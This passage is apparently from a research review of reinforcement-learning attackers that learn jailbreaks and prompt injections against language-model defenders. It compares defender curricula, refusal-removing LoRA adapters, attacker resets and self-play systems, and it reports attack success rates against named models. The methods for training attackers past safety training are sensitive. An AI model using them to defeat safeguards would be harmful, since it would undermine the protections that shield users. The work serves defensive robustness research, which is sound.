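| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Without attack training, the same Qwen model never succeeded against five of the six defenders, and reached an ASR@10 of 0.2% against the other, Muse-Spark-1.2. SecOPD is a training method meant to protect a model against attackers that adapt to it, so the 87.1% is a poor result for that defence.

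Attack success still depends on the kind of task. Against GPT-6-Luna, ASR@10 was 80.0% on the GitHub cases, 47.0% on daily life and 15.0% on shopping. Against Terra, the attacker reached 45.0% on AgentDyn and 29.9% on a different benchmark, AgentDojo. Changing Terra's reasoning effort made little difference. On AgentDyn, ASR@10 was 48.4% at low effort and 43.6% at high effort.

Even a modest transfer rate can give the attacker a starting point for more training. Yin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker against Muse-Spark-1.2, again on the GitHub cases only. ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3% overall, and reached about 74% on each of the two domains outside the training data. The gain carried over to the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported to be more resistant to injections. Against that version, the attacker reached 73.9% with the extra training and 22.0% without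 it.

The same approach might extend to GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family. Without training on Sol, the Terra attacker had an ASR@1 of 7.9% and an ASR@10 of 16.7% against it on the GitHub cases. The Terra stage began with lower rates, 1.9% and 6.1%, so Sol passes the pre-stage test. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, so it is unknown whether the attacker would improve.

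### Weakening one model by degrees

A developer who has the defender's weights doesn't have to search for suitable products, because the defender itself can supply the intermediate steps. Burzyński and colleagues fine-tune the defender to stop refusing harmful requests and store the change in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. They then apply the adapter at a chosen strength α:

W = W₀ + α ΔW

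Here W₀ is the original weights and ΔW is the adapter's change to them. At α = 1 the model rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original defender. In the default version, α falls from 1 to 0 in five equal steps. A judge scores each attack out of 100, giving no credit for general discussion or for merely avoiding a refusal. The attacker moves to the next step when a group of attacks averages at least 60.

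They compared this with direct training against the original defender and with the propensity bound (PRBO), a near-success bonus that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2025. PRBO scores replies from the weakened copy, then adjusts for how likely the original defender was to write them.

In the first experiment, each attacker trained on a single harmful request. Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which a lightly prepared attacker had failed thousands of times but which the weakened copy answered readily. They used four requests for each of three set-ups: Google's Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 cases. Direct training and PRBO each rose above zero in only one case, at 16% and 10% respectively.

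The curriculum's average success rates ranged from 26% to 61% against gpt-oss-120b and from under 1% to 50% against Gemma. Against Gemma, some runs produced no successful attacks.

A second experiment trained each attacker on eight requests together and tested it on 39 others. The ranking changed:

| Defender | Direct training | Curriculum | PRBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
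| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Against gpt-oss-120b, direct training did as well as the curriculum. Burzyński and colleagues cite a hypothesis from Chowdhury and colleagues that a mixture of easy and hard requests forms a natural curriculum. An attacker can learn on the requests the defender sometimes answers and apply what it learns to the rest. A sequence of defenders is therefore most useful when no task in the training set is easy enough for the attacker to start on. The GPT-5.6 models were such a case, since neither direct run ended with a success in any of the three domains.

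PRBO's poor results on single requests are harder to explain. Its attackers often kept refusing to write attacks. Burzyński and colleagues removed those refusals in one setting by fine-tuning the attacker first, but only one of three runs then succeeded. They also tried groups of 256 attacks instead of 64, but all three of those runs failed.

### How large a step can be

The adapter lets a researcher vary the gap between defenders while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with commercial models. Burzyński and colleagues did this for one request against Gemma, with three runs for each setting. With steps of 0.5 in α, all three attackers got as far as the original defender and then failed. With steps of 0.2 they did consistently well, and steps of 0.1 were no better. This supports the Terra result, which came from a very different setting, since in both cases the attacker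 could not cross a gap in one step but could cross it in smaller ones.

Attackers could also fail if they moved to the next defender too early. When the required mean score was only 20, one of the three attackers failed before reaching the original defender. Required scores between 40 and 90 all worked, but attackers took nearly twice as many steps to reach the original defender at 90 as at 60.

This rule tests the attacker only against its current defender, while Yin and colleagues test it against the next one. The simpler rule is reasonable when each defender is a slightly less weakened version of the last, but it can mislead when the defenders are separate products. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, so a rule based on current success would have moved it on to Luna, even though it failed against Luna.

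*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) took an earlier, coarser approach. It made three weakened copies of the defender by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions and answers for one, two or three passes, then trained the attacker against the copies from weakest to strongest. The attacker's reward rose steadily when it trained against these copies, but not when it trained against the original defender. However, weaker defenders yield more reward even if the attacker doesn't improve, so the reward curves alone are weak evidence that the attacker learned more from the curriculum.

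### A head start before co-training

The attacker's reward can also vanish during co-training, so Bullwinkel and colleagues first train their attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, then co-train it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. Besides the gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, this initial training lowered the average attack success rate against the final defender on Do-Anything-Now, a collection of real-world jailbreaks, from 29.4% to 22.9%.

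The attacker probably moves from a harder defender to an easier one here, the reverse of a normal curriculum. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because training against a relatively strong model produced more effective attacks that also transferred better. For co-training, the attacker needs to win some of the time at the start. The defender needs this too, because its safety reward varies only if some attacks succeed.

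Imitation is another way to give an attacker a head start. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes an attacker that must write whole agent tasks, including the tools and what they return. The untrained model couldn't do this reliably, so it first learned to imitate tasks that a Gemini model had rewritten as attacks. Guo and colleagues began with 2,000 imitation examples, which raised average ASR across eight defenders from 56% to about 65% and made the attacks more varied.

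Imitation helps an attacker that refuses or can't write a usable attack, but usable attacks may still fail every time. In the single-request experiments of Burzyński and colleagues, the attackers that trained directly against the original defender had already been fine-tuned not to refuse, yet they had no success in 11 of the 12 cases.

During co-training, the defender gets harder to attack as it learns, which creates a curriculum without anyone choosing the stages. OpenAI relies on this for GPT-Red, which trained at the same time as its defenders and had to find stronger attacks as they improved. However, the size of each step depends on how quickly the defender learns, and it may learn too quickly for the attacker to keep up. A developer could apply the pre-stage test during co-training and stop updating the defender whenever too few groups are informative.

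### Finding and paying for the steps

The procedure of Yin and colleagues can fail at its second step if no available model is harder to attack than the last one but still beatable. OpenAI happened to offer a suitable model, Luna, between GPT-5-nano and Terra. Without it, the best result in the table against Terra would have been 1.6%. Outsiders depend on which models companies sell and how long they keep older ones available. A developer can use its own weights to build defenders that get harder more gradually, but the evidence for that method comes from two open models and one narrow kind of request.

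Queries to commercial defenders also cost money. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted on Willison's weblog, a million input tokens cost $1 for Luna, $2.50 for Terra and $5 for Sol, and a million output tokens cost $6, $15 and $30 respectively. If a stage used 15,000 attacks, as PISmith's ablation did, and each took 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, querying the defender would cost $390 for Luna, $975 for Terra and $1,950 for Sol. Agents that take many steps per task could cost much more.

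However, a curriculum does much of its training on the cheaper models, and the test before each stage can prevent an expensive failure. On the same assumptions, 1,800 attempts against Sol would cost $234. At the scale tested, the method with adapters cost Burzyński and colleagues about $50 for each single-request run and $200 for each run with several requests.

### One family of weaknesses

A sequence of defenders also influences which weaknesses the attacker learns to exploit. During the Luna stage, an attack that would beat Terra but not Luna earns no reward, so training makes it less likely whenever other attacks in its group succeed. By the time a curriculum reaches its final defender, the attacker may have nearly stopped producing attacks that work only against that defender.

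The attackers in these studies tend to settle on a few approaches. Burzyński and colleagues found that attackers trained separately, with different seeds and requests, arrived at similar strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker narrow to a small set of approaches, and suggest this may be why their co-trained defender still struggled with Do-Anything-Now. Neither team compared the variety of attacks produced by attackers trained with and without a sequence of defenders, so the narrowing may come from GRPO itself.

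A narrow attacker could also transfer to six unfamiliar defenders by exploiting one weakness that many models share. That weakness is well worth fixing, but a developer who trains Terra on this attacker's output may fix only that one, and the 45.0% success rate doesn't show how many others remain.

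## Restarting the attacker and varying the defenders

A defender curriculum keeps the same attacker weights throughout, so the attacker uses strategies it learned against earlier defenders on each new one. If those strategies mostly target a weakness that the developer has since patched, the attacker stalls because it has specialised. The remedy is to undo or prevent that specialisation.

Let q be the share of the attacker's attempts that use an approach the defender hasn't learned to resist, and w the chance that such an attempt works. If every other attempt fails, the success rate is

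s = q × w

Suppose a beginner tries unpatched approaches in 2% of its attacks and succeeds with 10% of those, for a success rate of 0.2%. A heavily trained attacker succeeds with half of them but tries them only once in 10,000 attacks, so its success rate is 0.005%, a fortieth of the beginner's. In groups of eight, about 1.6% of the beginner's groups would be informative and 0.04% of the trained attacker's. GRPO can't correct this, because a group in which every attack fails produces no update.

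A *reset* returns the attacker's weights to an earlier state, usually the starting model, which raises q and lowers w. Training against several different defenders at once is meant to keep q from collapsing while w continues to rise.

### Active Attacks, round by round

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, combine resets with a defender that changes between rounds. Their attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that starts with a short supervised warm-up. Meta's Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, reads each reply and estimates the probability that it is harmful, and that probability is the reward. The method runs as follows:

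1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps against the current defender. Store its attacks and their rewards in a replay buffer, a memory from which training can reuse them, and copy the successful ones into a permanent collection.
2. Instruct the defender to refuse each collected attack, and record the refusals.
3. Fine-tune the defender on these pairs of attack and refusal.
4. Return the attacker to its starting weights and empty the replay buffer, but keep the permanent collection.
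5. Repeat until the attacker has trained for 5,000 steps in all, with four defender updates along the way.
6. Train a last attacker to imitate the whole collection, draw 1,024 attacks from it, and use them to fine-tune the final defender.

Emptying the buffer makes sense because its rewards are out of date. An attack that scored 0.9 last round may score zero against the patched defender, and an attacker trained on the old score would relearn that attack. The order of the rounds may also have too much influence on a defender trained on them one after another, so the last step trains the final defender on all the rounds together.

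The attacker's objective comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best. The target probability of an attack x is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

p₀(x) is the attack's probability under the reference model, r(x) is its average harmfulness score and β is 0.1. An attack that always draws a harmful reply gets a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while one that never does gets a weight of 1. Once the defender has learned to refuse the first attack, that attack's weight also drops to 1, and training no longer favors it.

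This objective should produce variety even against a fixed defender, but Yun and colleagues found that it didn't produce enough. The baseline attacker, trained with the same objective but no defender updates, varied its wording but settled into a single category of harm in the published examples. With Active Attacks, the attacker covered six of the classifier's eleven categories. Part of that breadth may be classifier error, because some of its published "attacks" are ordinary questions that the classifier had marked as leading to harmful replies.

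### What the cross-test compares

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small defenders on the attacks each method had collected, then tested every defender against attacks from six methods. Defenders trained with Active Attacks resisted 99.71% of attacks on average, compared with 91.00% for the GFlowNet baseline and 39.59% with no fine-tuning. The extra defender training added 78 minutes (about 6%) to 22 hours and 34 minutes, and both methods used the same number of scored attacks.

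The averages understate the difference because two of the six methods rarely succeed even against untrained defenders, which resist about 98% of their attacks. Over the four methods that use reinforcement learning, the defense rates are about 99.7% and 86.7%, up from about 10% for untrained defenders. But the six methods include Active Attacks itself, whose defender had trained on similar attacks. Excluding Active Attacks narrows the gap to 99.7% against 94.8%.

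The cross-test looks only at the two leading methods. Each attacker faces the defender that was trained on the other one's attacks:

| Defender model | Active Attacks' attacker against the baseline's defender | Baseline's attacker against Active Attacks' defender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |
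| Average | 28.14% | 0.24% |

The abstract reports the Qwen row as an improvement in the cross-attack success rate from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. The two figures come from different attackers and different defenders, so the ratio doesn't measure how much one attacker improved against one defender. The ratio is also imprecise, because 0.07% is about one success in 1,400 attacks and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of 25.5 points across three seeds. The averages give a ratio of roughly 115, and for Llama the ratio is undefined.

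The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Each defender trained on the baseline's attacks remained vulnerable to about a quarter or more of the new ones, while those trained on the new attacks blocked almost all of the baseline's. Yun and colleagues also used the new attacks found against the small Qwen model to fine-tune nine other models of up to 70 billion parameters. Defense rates ranged from 97.5% to 99.4%, compared with 56.2% to 99.7% when the baseline's attacks were used.

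### What the reset contributed

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the reset, because the baseline differs from Active Attacks in three ways: its defender never changes, its attacker keeps its weights, and its replay buffer is never emptied. The October 2025 version of the paper has no run that updates the defender without resetting the attacker. Yun and colleagues also added their method to two other attackers, one trained with REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) and the other with PPO plus a novelty bonus. Both became stronger than their ordinary versions, but these tests also applied all of the method's changes at once.

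The reset may matter less with the GFlowNet objective than with some others. If the attacks that a GFlowNet attacker generates most often all stop working, its target distribution is the reference model. Training would then move the attacker back towards its starting point even without a reset, though more slowly. A GRPO attacker with no KL penalty has no such pull towards the reference model, so a reset might help it more, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

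There is no comparison of reset intervals either. Yun and colleagues report that the variety of attacks rose for five rounds and then levelled off, which helps in choosing the number of rounds but is little help in deciding whether each should last 200 steps or 2,000. With a fixed budget, more frequent resets leave the attacker less time to learn anything difficult before it starts again.

### Resets against overfitting to early experience

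Evidence that a reset alone can help comes from research outside language models. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that programs learning video games and simulated movement can overfit to their first experiences so badly that they no longer learn from later ones. In an extreme case, they updated a program 100,000 times on its first 100 data points and then trained it normally, and it still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

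A second experiment started with a program that was failing because it updated its weights too often on old data. A fresh copy, given everything the failing program had recorded, learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The recorded experience was therefore good enough, but the original network had lost the ability to use it.

Their remedy was to periodically reinitialise some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. Across 26 Atari games, this raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of results) from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 1 is human performance. On simulated movement tasks, it raised one algorithm's score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762.

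Resets helped most when training reused old data heavily. At 32 updates per step of new experience, resets raised the score from 301 to 651, but at one update per step the score fell from 500 to 401, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. GRPO attackers usually train on each attack only a few times before writing new ones, so they are closer to the one-update case, where resets didn't help.

Nikishin and colleagues found that keeping the replay buffer was essential, and that clearing it meant learning almost from scratch. Active Attacks clears it, reasonably, because the defender has changed. A compromise would be to keep the old attacks but run them against the new defender and store the new scores. This would require one reply and one verdict per attack, and it would give the restarted attacker examples of whatever the patch had missed. Yun and colleagues didn't try this.

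Nikishin and colleagues also describe a program that made no progress on a task with rare rewards, even though about 2% of its recorded attempts had succeeded. Resets fixed this, which led them to conclude that the program was exploring adequately but failing to learn from its successes. An attacker with no successes has an exploration problem instead, and a reset gives it nothing new to learn from unless the starting model happens to succeed sometimes.

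### AlphaStar's exploiters

The closest precedent for a reset attacker is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained a league of players with different jobs. The *main agents*, like the defender in red teaming, were the players DeepMind wanted to make strong. The *exploiters*, like the attacker, were trained to expose the main agents' weaknesses.

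DeepMind never reset the main agents. A *main exploiter* trained against the current main agents until it beat all three in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit. The program then saved a frozen copy as a permanent opponent and returned the exploiter to its starting weights. *League exploiters* trained to find weaknesses shared by every player in the league, and had a 25% chance of a reset each time the program saved a copy of one. A reset erases an exploiter's learned habits, but its discoveries remain part of training because the main agents keep playing against the frozen copy. The permanent collection in Active Attacks also preserves what the attacker found before a reset.

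Active Attacks resets the attacker after a fixed number of steps, regardless of its progress, while an AlphaStar exploiter normally finished exploiting a weakness before it restarted.

Vinyals and colleagues had to deal with the cold start too, since a fresh exploiter might lose nearly every game against a main agent that had trained for weeks. If its chance of winning was below 20%, it could play earlier versions of the main agents instead. The program picked among these with a weight of

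x(1 − x)

where x is the exploiter's chance of beating that version. This is half the informative-group formula for K = 2. A past version that the exploiter beats half the time gets about 25 times the weight of one that it beats 1% of the time. So AlphaStar gave each restarted exploiter its own defender curriculum.

The exploiters helped in a simplified test. Main agents trained without them reached 1,540 Elo (a scale of playing strength). Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. But the test only varied which exploiters were included and didn't compare exploiters that reset with ones that don't.

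*TStarBot-X* (2020) suggests that resets don't guarantee variety. It followed AlphaStar's league design with a small fraction of the computing power, and strategies across the league were still very limited after five days of training. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and reports that they were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's undirected exploiters. Giving a restarted attacker specific goals may therefore help more than the restart itself.

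AlphaStar also provides evidence for the other remedy, varying the opponents. Main agents that played only the latest versions of themselves reached 1,519 Elo, nearly as high as those that also played past versions, but they forgot more. Their win rate against their hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents that played both.

### Keeping the attacker and changing its opponents

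GPT-Red, OpenAI's large automated attacker, trains against many defenders without having its weights reset. In each round of self-play, the training program picks a task, a defender and a place to insert the attack, such as a tool's output. The attacker tests draft attacks on that defender, then submits one. If the attack is invalid, the program rejects it and gives the attacker a reward of 0. If it is valid, the program inserts it and the defender continues its task. The attacker earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward if it resists the attack and still finishes the task. Both models then update.

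In OpenAI's preliminary runs, an attacker trained against only one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to look for each one's particular weakness. To test this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. These attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them.

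Training against several defenders doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Suppose one general attack beats each of nine defenders 40% of the time, while nine specialised attacks each beat a different defender 90% of the time and never beat the others. An attacker that can't tell which defender it faces would succeed only 10% of the time with a randomly chosen specialised attack, so it would learn the general one. If it can tell, it can choose the matching specialised attack and succeed 90% of the time. GPT-Red can find out which defender it faces because it may query the defender a limited number of times before submitting an attack. It sometimes sees the defender's whole response, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token.

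These trial queries may explain part of why GPT-Red doesn't need to reset its weights. It can look for a weakness during the attempt, so its weights don't have to store one particular attack. Training can raise w in the earlier formula by making it better at searching, without fixing in advance which approach it will use. An attacker that must write its attack without trial queries, as in Active Attacks, lacks this advantage.

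OpenAI studied the dynamics in smaller self-play runs, in which the attacker had to make a GPT-5-series defender break a higher-priority instruction. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defender patched a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. More complex strategies appeared later in training. This is direct evidence that an attacker can move on from a patched weakness without a reset, at least while the defender still has other weaknesses it can find.

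OpenAI also saved attackers and defenders at several points in training and played them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly all the saved defenders, so the attacker hadn't just swapped one narrow skill for another. OpenAI says that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and collapsed more often, but it hasn't published those results.

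Learning attackers were also better for the defender. OpenAI trained defenders against a frozen language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with trial queries, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. However, the frozen attackers had no red-team training, so the comparison shows that training the attacker helps the defender. Because a reset attacker is also trained, the comparison doesn't show whether the attacker should keep its weights between rounds.

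Other parts of the design could also have kept GPT-Red learning. On jailbreak tasks, a rubric bases its reward on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so some failures earn partial credit. GPT-Red also started from GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than the attackers in most other studies, and OpenAI gave it about as much computing power as a recent production model's reinforcement learning used.

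A mixture of defenders can also keep the average share of informative groups high while very few of those groups come from the most robust defender. Suppose an attacker succeeds 0.1%, 10% and 50% of the time against three defenders, and trains in groups of eight on each equally often. About 52% of all its groups are informative, but only one informative group in 200 comes from the most robust defender. As in RL-Hammer's joint training, whether the attacker ever breaks that defender depends on whether what it learns from the other two carries over.

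### Sending a beginner against a hardened defender

Resetting the attacker removes its old habits but also its skill, while the defender keeps everything it has learned. Each restart therefore pits a weaker attacker against a stronger defender, which can recreate the cold start.

The results of Yun and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a newly reset attacker would struggle against robust defenders. One of their six methods only imitates known harmful prompts, with no reinforcement learning, so it is a reasonable stand-in for such an attacker. It succeeded about 1.6% of the time against untrained defenders and 0.17% against defenders trained with Active Attacks. With success-or-failure reward and groups of eight, the share of informative groups would drop from about 12% to 1.4%.

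Active Attacks avoids the worst of this problem. Its reward is a probability, so failed attacks still get different scores. Its restarted attackers train against defenders that have not yet trained on attacks from every round, and those defenders are small models that were easy to break at first. None of these conditions would hold for a developer who reset a GRPO attacker and trained it with a strict judge against a robust commercial model.

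Yin and colleagues ran essentially that experiment against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker that began from its starting weights never succeeded in testing, and only the one that had kept its weights from training against two earlier defenders made real progress.

But old weights can also be nearly useless, as they were for the attacker moved from GPT-4o-mini to Luna and for the one Wen and colleagues moved from an easy model to GPT-4o. These results suggest keeping the weights when some of what the attacker has learned still works on the next defender. When none of it does, a reset loses little but may not gain much either.

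Before each new round, a developer could use the pre-stage test from Yin and colleagues to decide whether to restart the attacker. The developer would run both the current attacker and the starting model against the updated defender, then continue with whichever has more informative groups. If neither has any, the restarted attacker could begin against older versions of the defender, as AlphaStar's exploiters did. A developer that trains its own defender can easily store those versions, but each restarted attacker has to work its way up to the current defender again.

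The evidence from Yin and from Wen also doesn't cover defenders trained to resist the attacker they face, because in both cases the next defender was a different product. In co-training, the defender has just learned to refuse exactly the attacks that the attacker prefers, so the attacker's old habits should do more harm and the case for a reset should be stronger.

Neither Yun and colleagues nor OpenAI ran the comparison that would test this. Researchers would make several copies of an attacker whose defender had just been patched against it, and give each copy the same number of further attempts. Some copies would keep their weights and others would be reset. Within each group, some would face only that defender and others a varied set. The researchers would record how soon each copy succeeded, how many different weaknesses it found, and how robust a defender became after training on its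 attacks. They would need to repeat this with defenders at several levels of robustness, because a reset that helps against a lightly patched 1.5-billion-parameter model could leave the attacker with no reward against a model like Terra.

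## Whether scoring, exploration or the choice of defender matters most

People who favour different remedies disagree first about the bottleneck. The reward may hide differences between failed attacks, the attacker may explore too little or learn too little from its successes, or the defender may be badly matched to the attacker.

Scoring, exploration and the choice of defender could each matter most in different training runs. Ranking them requires studies that change one factor and hold the rest constant, and few such studies exist.

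### Three methods against the same defenders

Yin and colleagues came closest when they compared PISmith with RL-Hammer and plain GRPO on InjecAgent. All three methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen attacker on the same tasks. RL-Hammer adds an easier defender, while PISmith sustains exploration and gives rare successes more weight. These are the shares of single attempts that succeeded (ASR@1):

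| Defender | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |

The weaker plain GRPO is against a defender, the more RL-Hammer and PISmith improve on it. Against GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer gained 75 points over plain GRPO and PISmith gained 84. The nine-point difference between them is small by comparison, and it is based on a single published result per method, produced by PISmith's developers. Part of both gains may be because plain GRPO kept the KL penalty, as it did in PISmith's ablation.

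All three attackers received instructions that already set out a general line of attack, so the comparison measures how well each method refines an approach more than how well it discovers one.

PISmith's lead is much larger on other tasks. On 13 question-answering and document benchmarks, again with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the defender, PISmith averaged 87%, RL-Hammer 48% and plain GRPO 5%. The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer was only 16 points (94% against 78%) on the benchmark that supplied the training examples, but 81 points (87% against 6%) on a task of finding a passage in a long text. RL-Hammer also learned successfully on the training benchmark, so most of PISmith's advantage here came from generalizing better to new tasks.

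RL-Hammer used 30,000 model queries in that training and PISmith used 15,000. Half of RL-Hammer's queries went to the undefended model, so both methods made about the same number of attempts on the hardened model.

### What changes at a cold start

PISmith and RL-Hammer both scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, more likely because of the defenders than the benchmark. The tests used AgentDyn, which is harder than InjecAgent, but PISmith reached 60% on AgentDyn against GPT-5-nano when trained on tasks from AgentDyn and one other benchmark.

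Better learning methods seem to help when successes are rare, while a cold start probably needs a new source of reward or a different opponent. The defender curriculum is good evidence that a different opponent helps, because it changed only the defenders and kept the same learning method.

Adding an easier defender isn't enough. RL-Hammer always trains with one and still failed, and PISmith's curriculum barely worked when it began with GPT-4o-mini.

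There is much less evidence that a new source of reward helps. None of the GPT-5.6 runs gave partial credit. In the closest tests, the near-success bonus that Burzyński and colleagues tried on single requests almost always failed, and credit for intermediate steps didn't help Prakash and Buvanesh's model. AUTO-RT made a large gain against Llama 2 7B Chat, but not from a true cold start, since plain training already had a few successes there. Partial credit might still work from a cold start if the defender's refusals differ in informative ways, and testing this on Luna could cost a few hundred dollars.

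Yin and colleagues argued in the PISmith paper that the difficulty of red teaming depends on the defender and "cannot be easily adjusted during training", which ruled out methods that rely on easier tasks. In *Climbing the Hill*, a team that included some of the same researchers then adjusted the difficulty by swapping the defender. The PISmith paper's diagnosis still holds for defenders that let a few attacks through, such as GPT-5-nano.

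### Removing one part at a time

The AdvGRPO ablation tests a different mixture of remedies, and it measures the robustness of the co-trained defender instead of the attacker's success. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts in turn. One version combined the reward scores before normalising them. Another started co-training with an untrained attacker. The last switched between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten. Each version ran with three random seeds for 300 steps. The table gives the average ASR against the final defender, in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds:

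| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| No separate normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| No attacker pre-training | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| One-step turns | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

Attacker pre-training appears to matter most, since removing it gives the highest average on every benchmark. On WildJailbreak, though, its lead over separate normalisation is only 1.7 points. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so a repeat could easily reverse their order.

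Even the benefit of either part is uncertain. Removing pre-training raised the WildJailbreak average by 10.3 points, with a standard error of about 10. If the true effect were that size and the spread stayed the same, an 80% chance of detecting it would require around 25 runs of each version. Nearly all the averages move in the same direction, but the four benchmarks test the same defenders, so their results aren't independent.

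The three runs without the head start had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the best and worst must be at least 29 points apart. Some of these defenders may therefore have turned out about as well as usual while at least one turned out badly. In that case, pre-training mainly guards against a bad run, perhaps one in which the attacker never started learning. Results for individual runs would show whether this is right, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

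The ablation also can't rank scoring against the other remedies, because every version kept the graded scores. It tests only how to combine them.

### An entropy bonus where successes are common

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried PISmith's entropy bonus, which had been essential against Meta-SecAlign-8B. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, one with no entropy control, one with the bonus, and one with OPEFO, a method that rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy. The bonus increased the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 and reduced their overlap in wording from 0.42 to 0.30. It also cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. OPEFO left the success rate at 83.8% and the difference in meaning at 0.30. The researchers read the attacks and found that neither method had produced a meaningfully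 wider range of strategies.

The bonus was also hard to tune. Entropy stayed moderate with a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it rose sharply and the attacks became incoherent.

These results don't contradict PISmith's, because the conditions were very different. An untrained attacker of this size succeeded against GPT-4.1 about a quarter of the time, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a much stronger bonus. Their lowest weight, 0.01, equals PISmith's highest, although they applied the bonus only to the first five tokens of each attack. Without the bonus, their attacker's entropy ended at 1.02, about twice the level below which PISmith's bonus switches on, so the bonus would probably have stayed off under PISmith's original settings.

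An exploration bonus therefore seems worthwhile when the attacker would otherwise find almost nothing, and it can do harm when the attacker is already succeeding. The adaptive weight is meant to handle both cases, but it can do so only if the developer sets the cap and the threshold to suit the defender.

Training against a changing defender may do more to vary an attacker's strategies. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe Self-RedTeam, in which one model learns to play both attacker and defender. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The fixed-defender attacker also strayed more from the original requests, so its high success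 rate overstates its skill.

However, co-training didn't prevent attacks from becoming less varied in AdvGRPO or in Tava's runs. Unlike both, Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for the attacker and defender, and it rewards the attacker for getting the defender to refuse harmless requests. Either difference could explain why its attacks stayed varied.

### Whether GRPO is unstable in co-training

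Paulus and colleagues found that GRPO made training unstable in AdvGame, with rewards that swung widely and a defender that got worse on validation data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed AdvGRPO, report that all their GRPO runs were stable, but they base this on different evidence, the defender's helpfulness with harmless requests, which stayed high in every run. In the ablation, the defender's safety varied a good deal between seeds in some versions.

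The training set-ups also shared little beyond GRPO. In AdvGame's GRPO version, a Qwen judge gave each reply a single score, the attacker began untrained, and both models updated together for up to 1,000 steps. AdvGRPO used GPT-4.1 to give several marks, normalised the resulting scores separately, pre-trained the attacker, updated the models in turns, and stopped by 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three of these differences one at a time and still saw no collapse in helpfulness. They did not remove all three together, which would have made the set-up closer to AdvGame's.

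AdvGame's own ablations suggest that the preference-based update isn't the main reason its final method did better. Two other features also set that method apart. The judge compares replies in pairs, and a slowly changing average of each model's recent weights writes the training text, so neither model has to chase every fluctuation in the other. These are the success rates against the final defenders:

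| AdvGame version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-style, paired comparisons, averaged weights | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| The same with separate scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| The same without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
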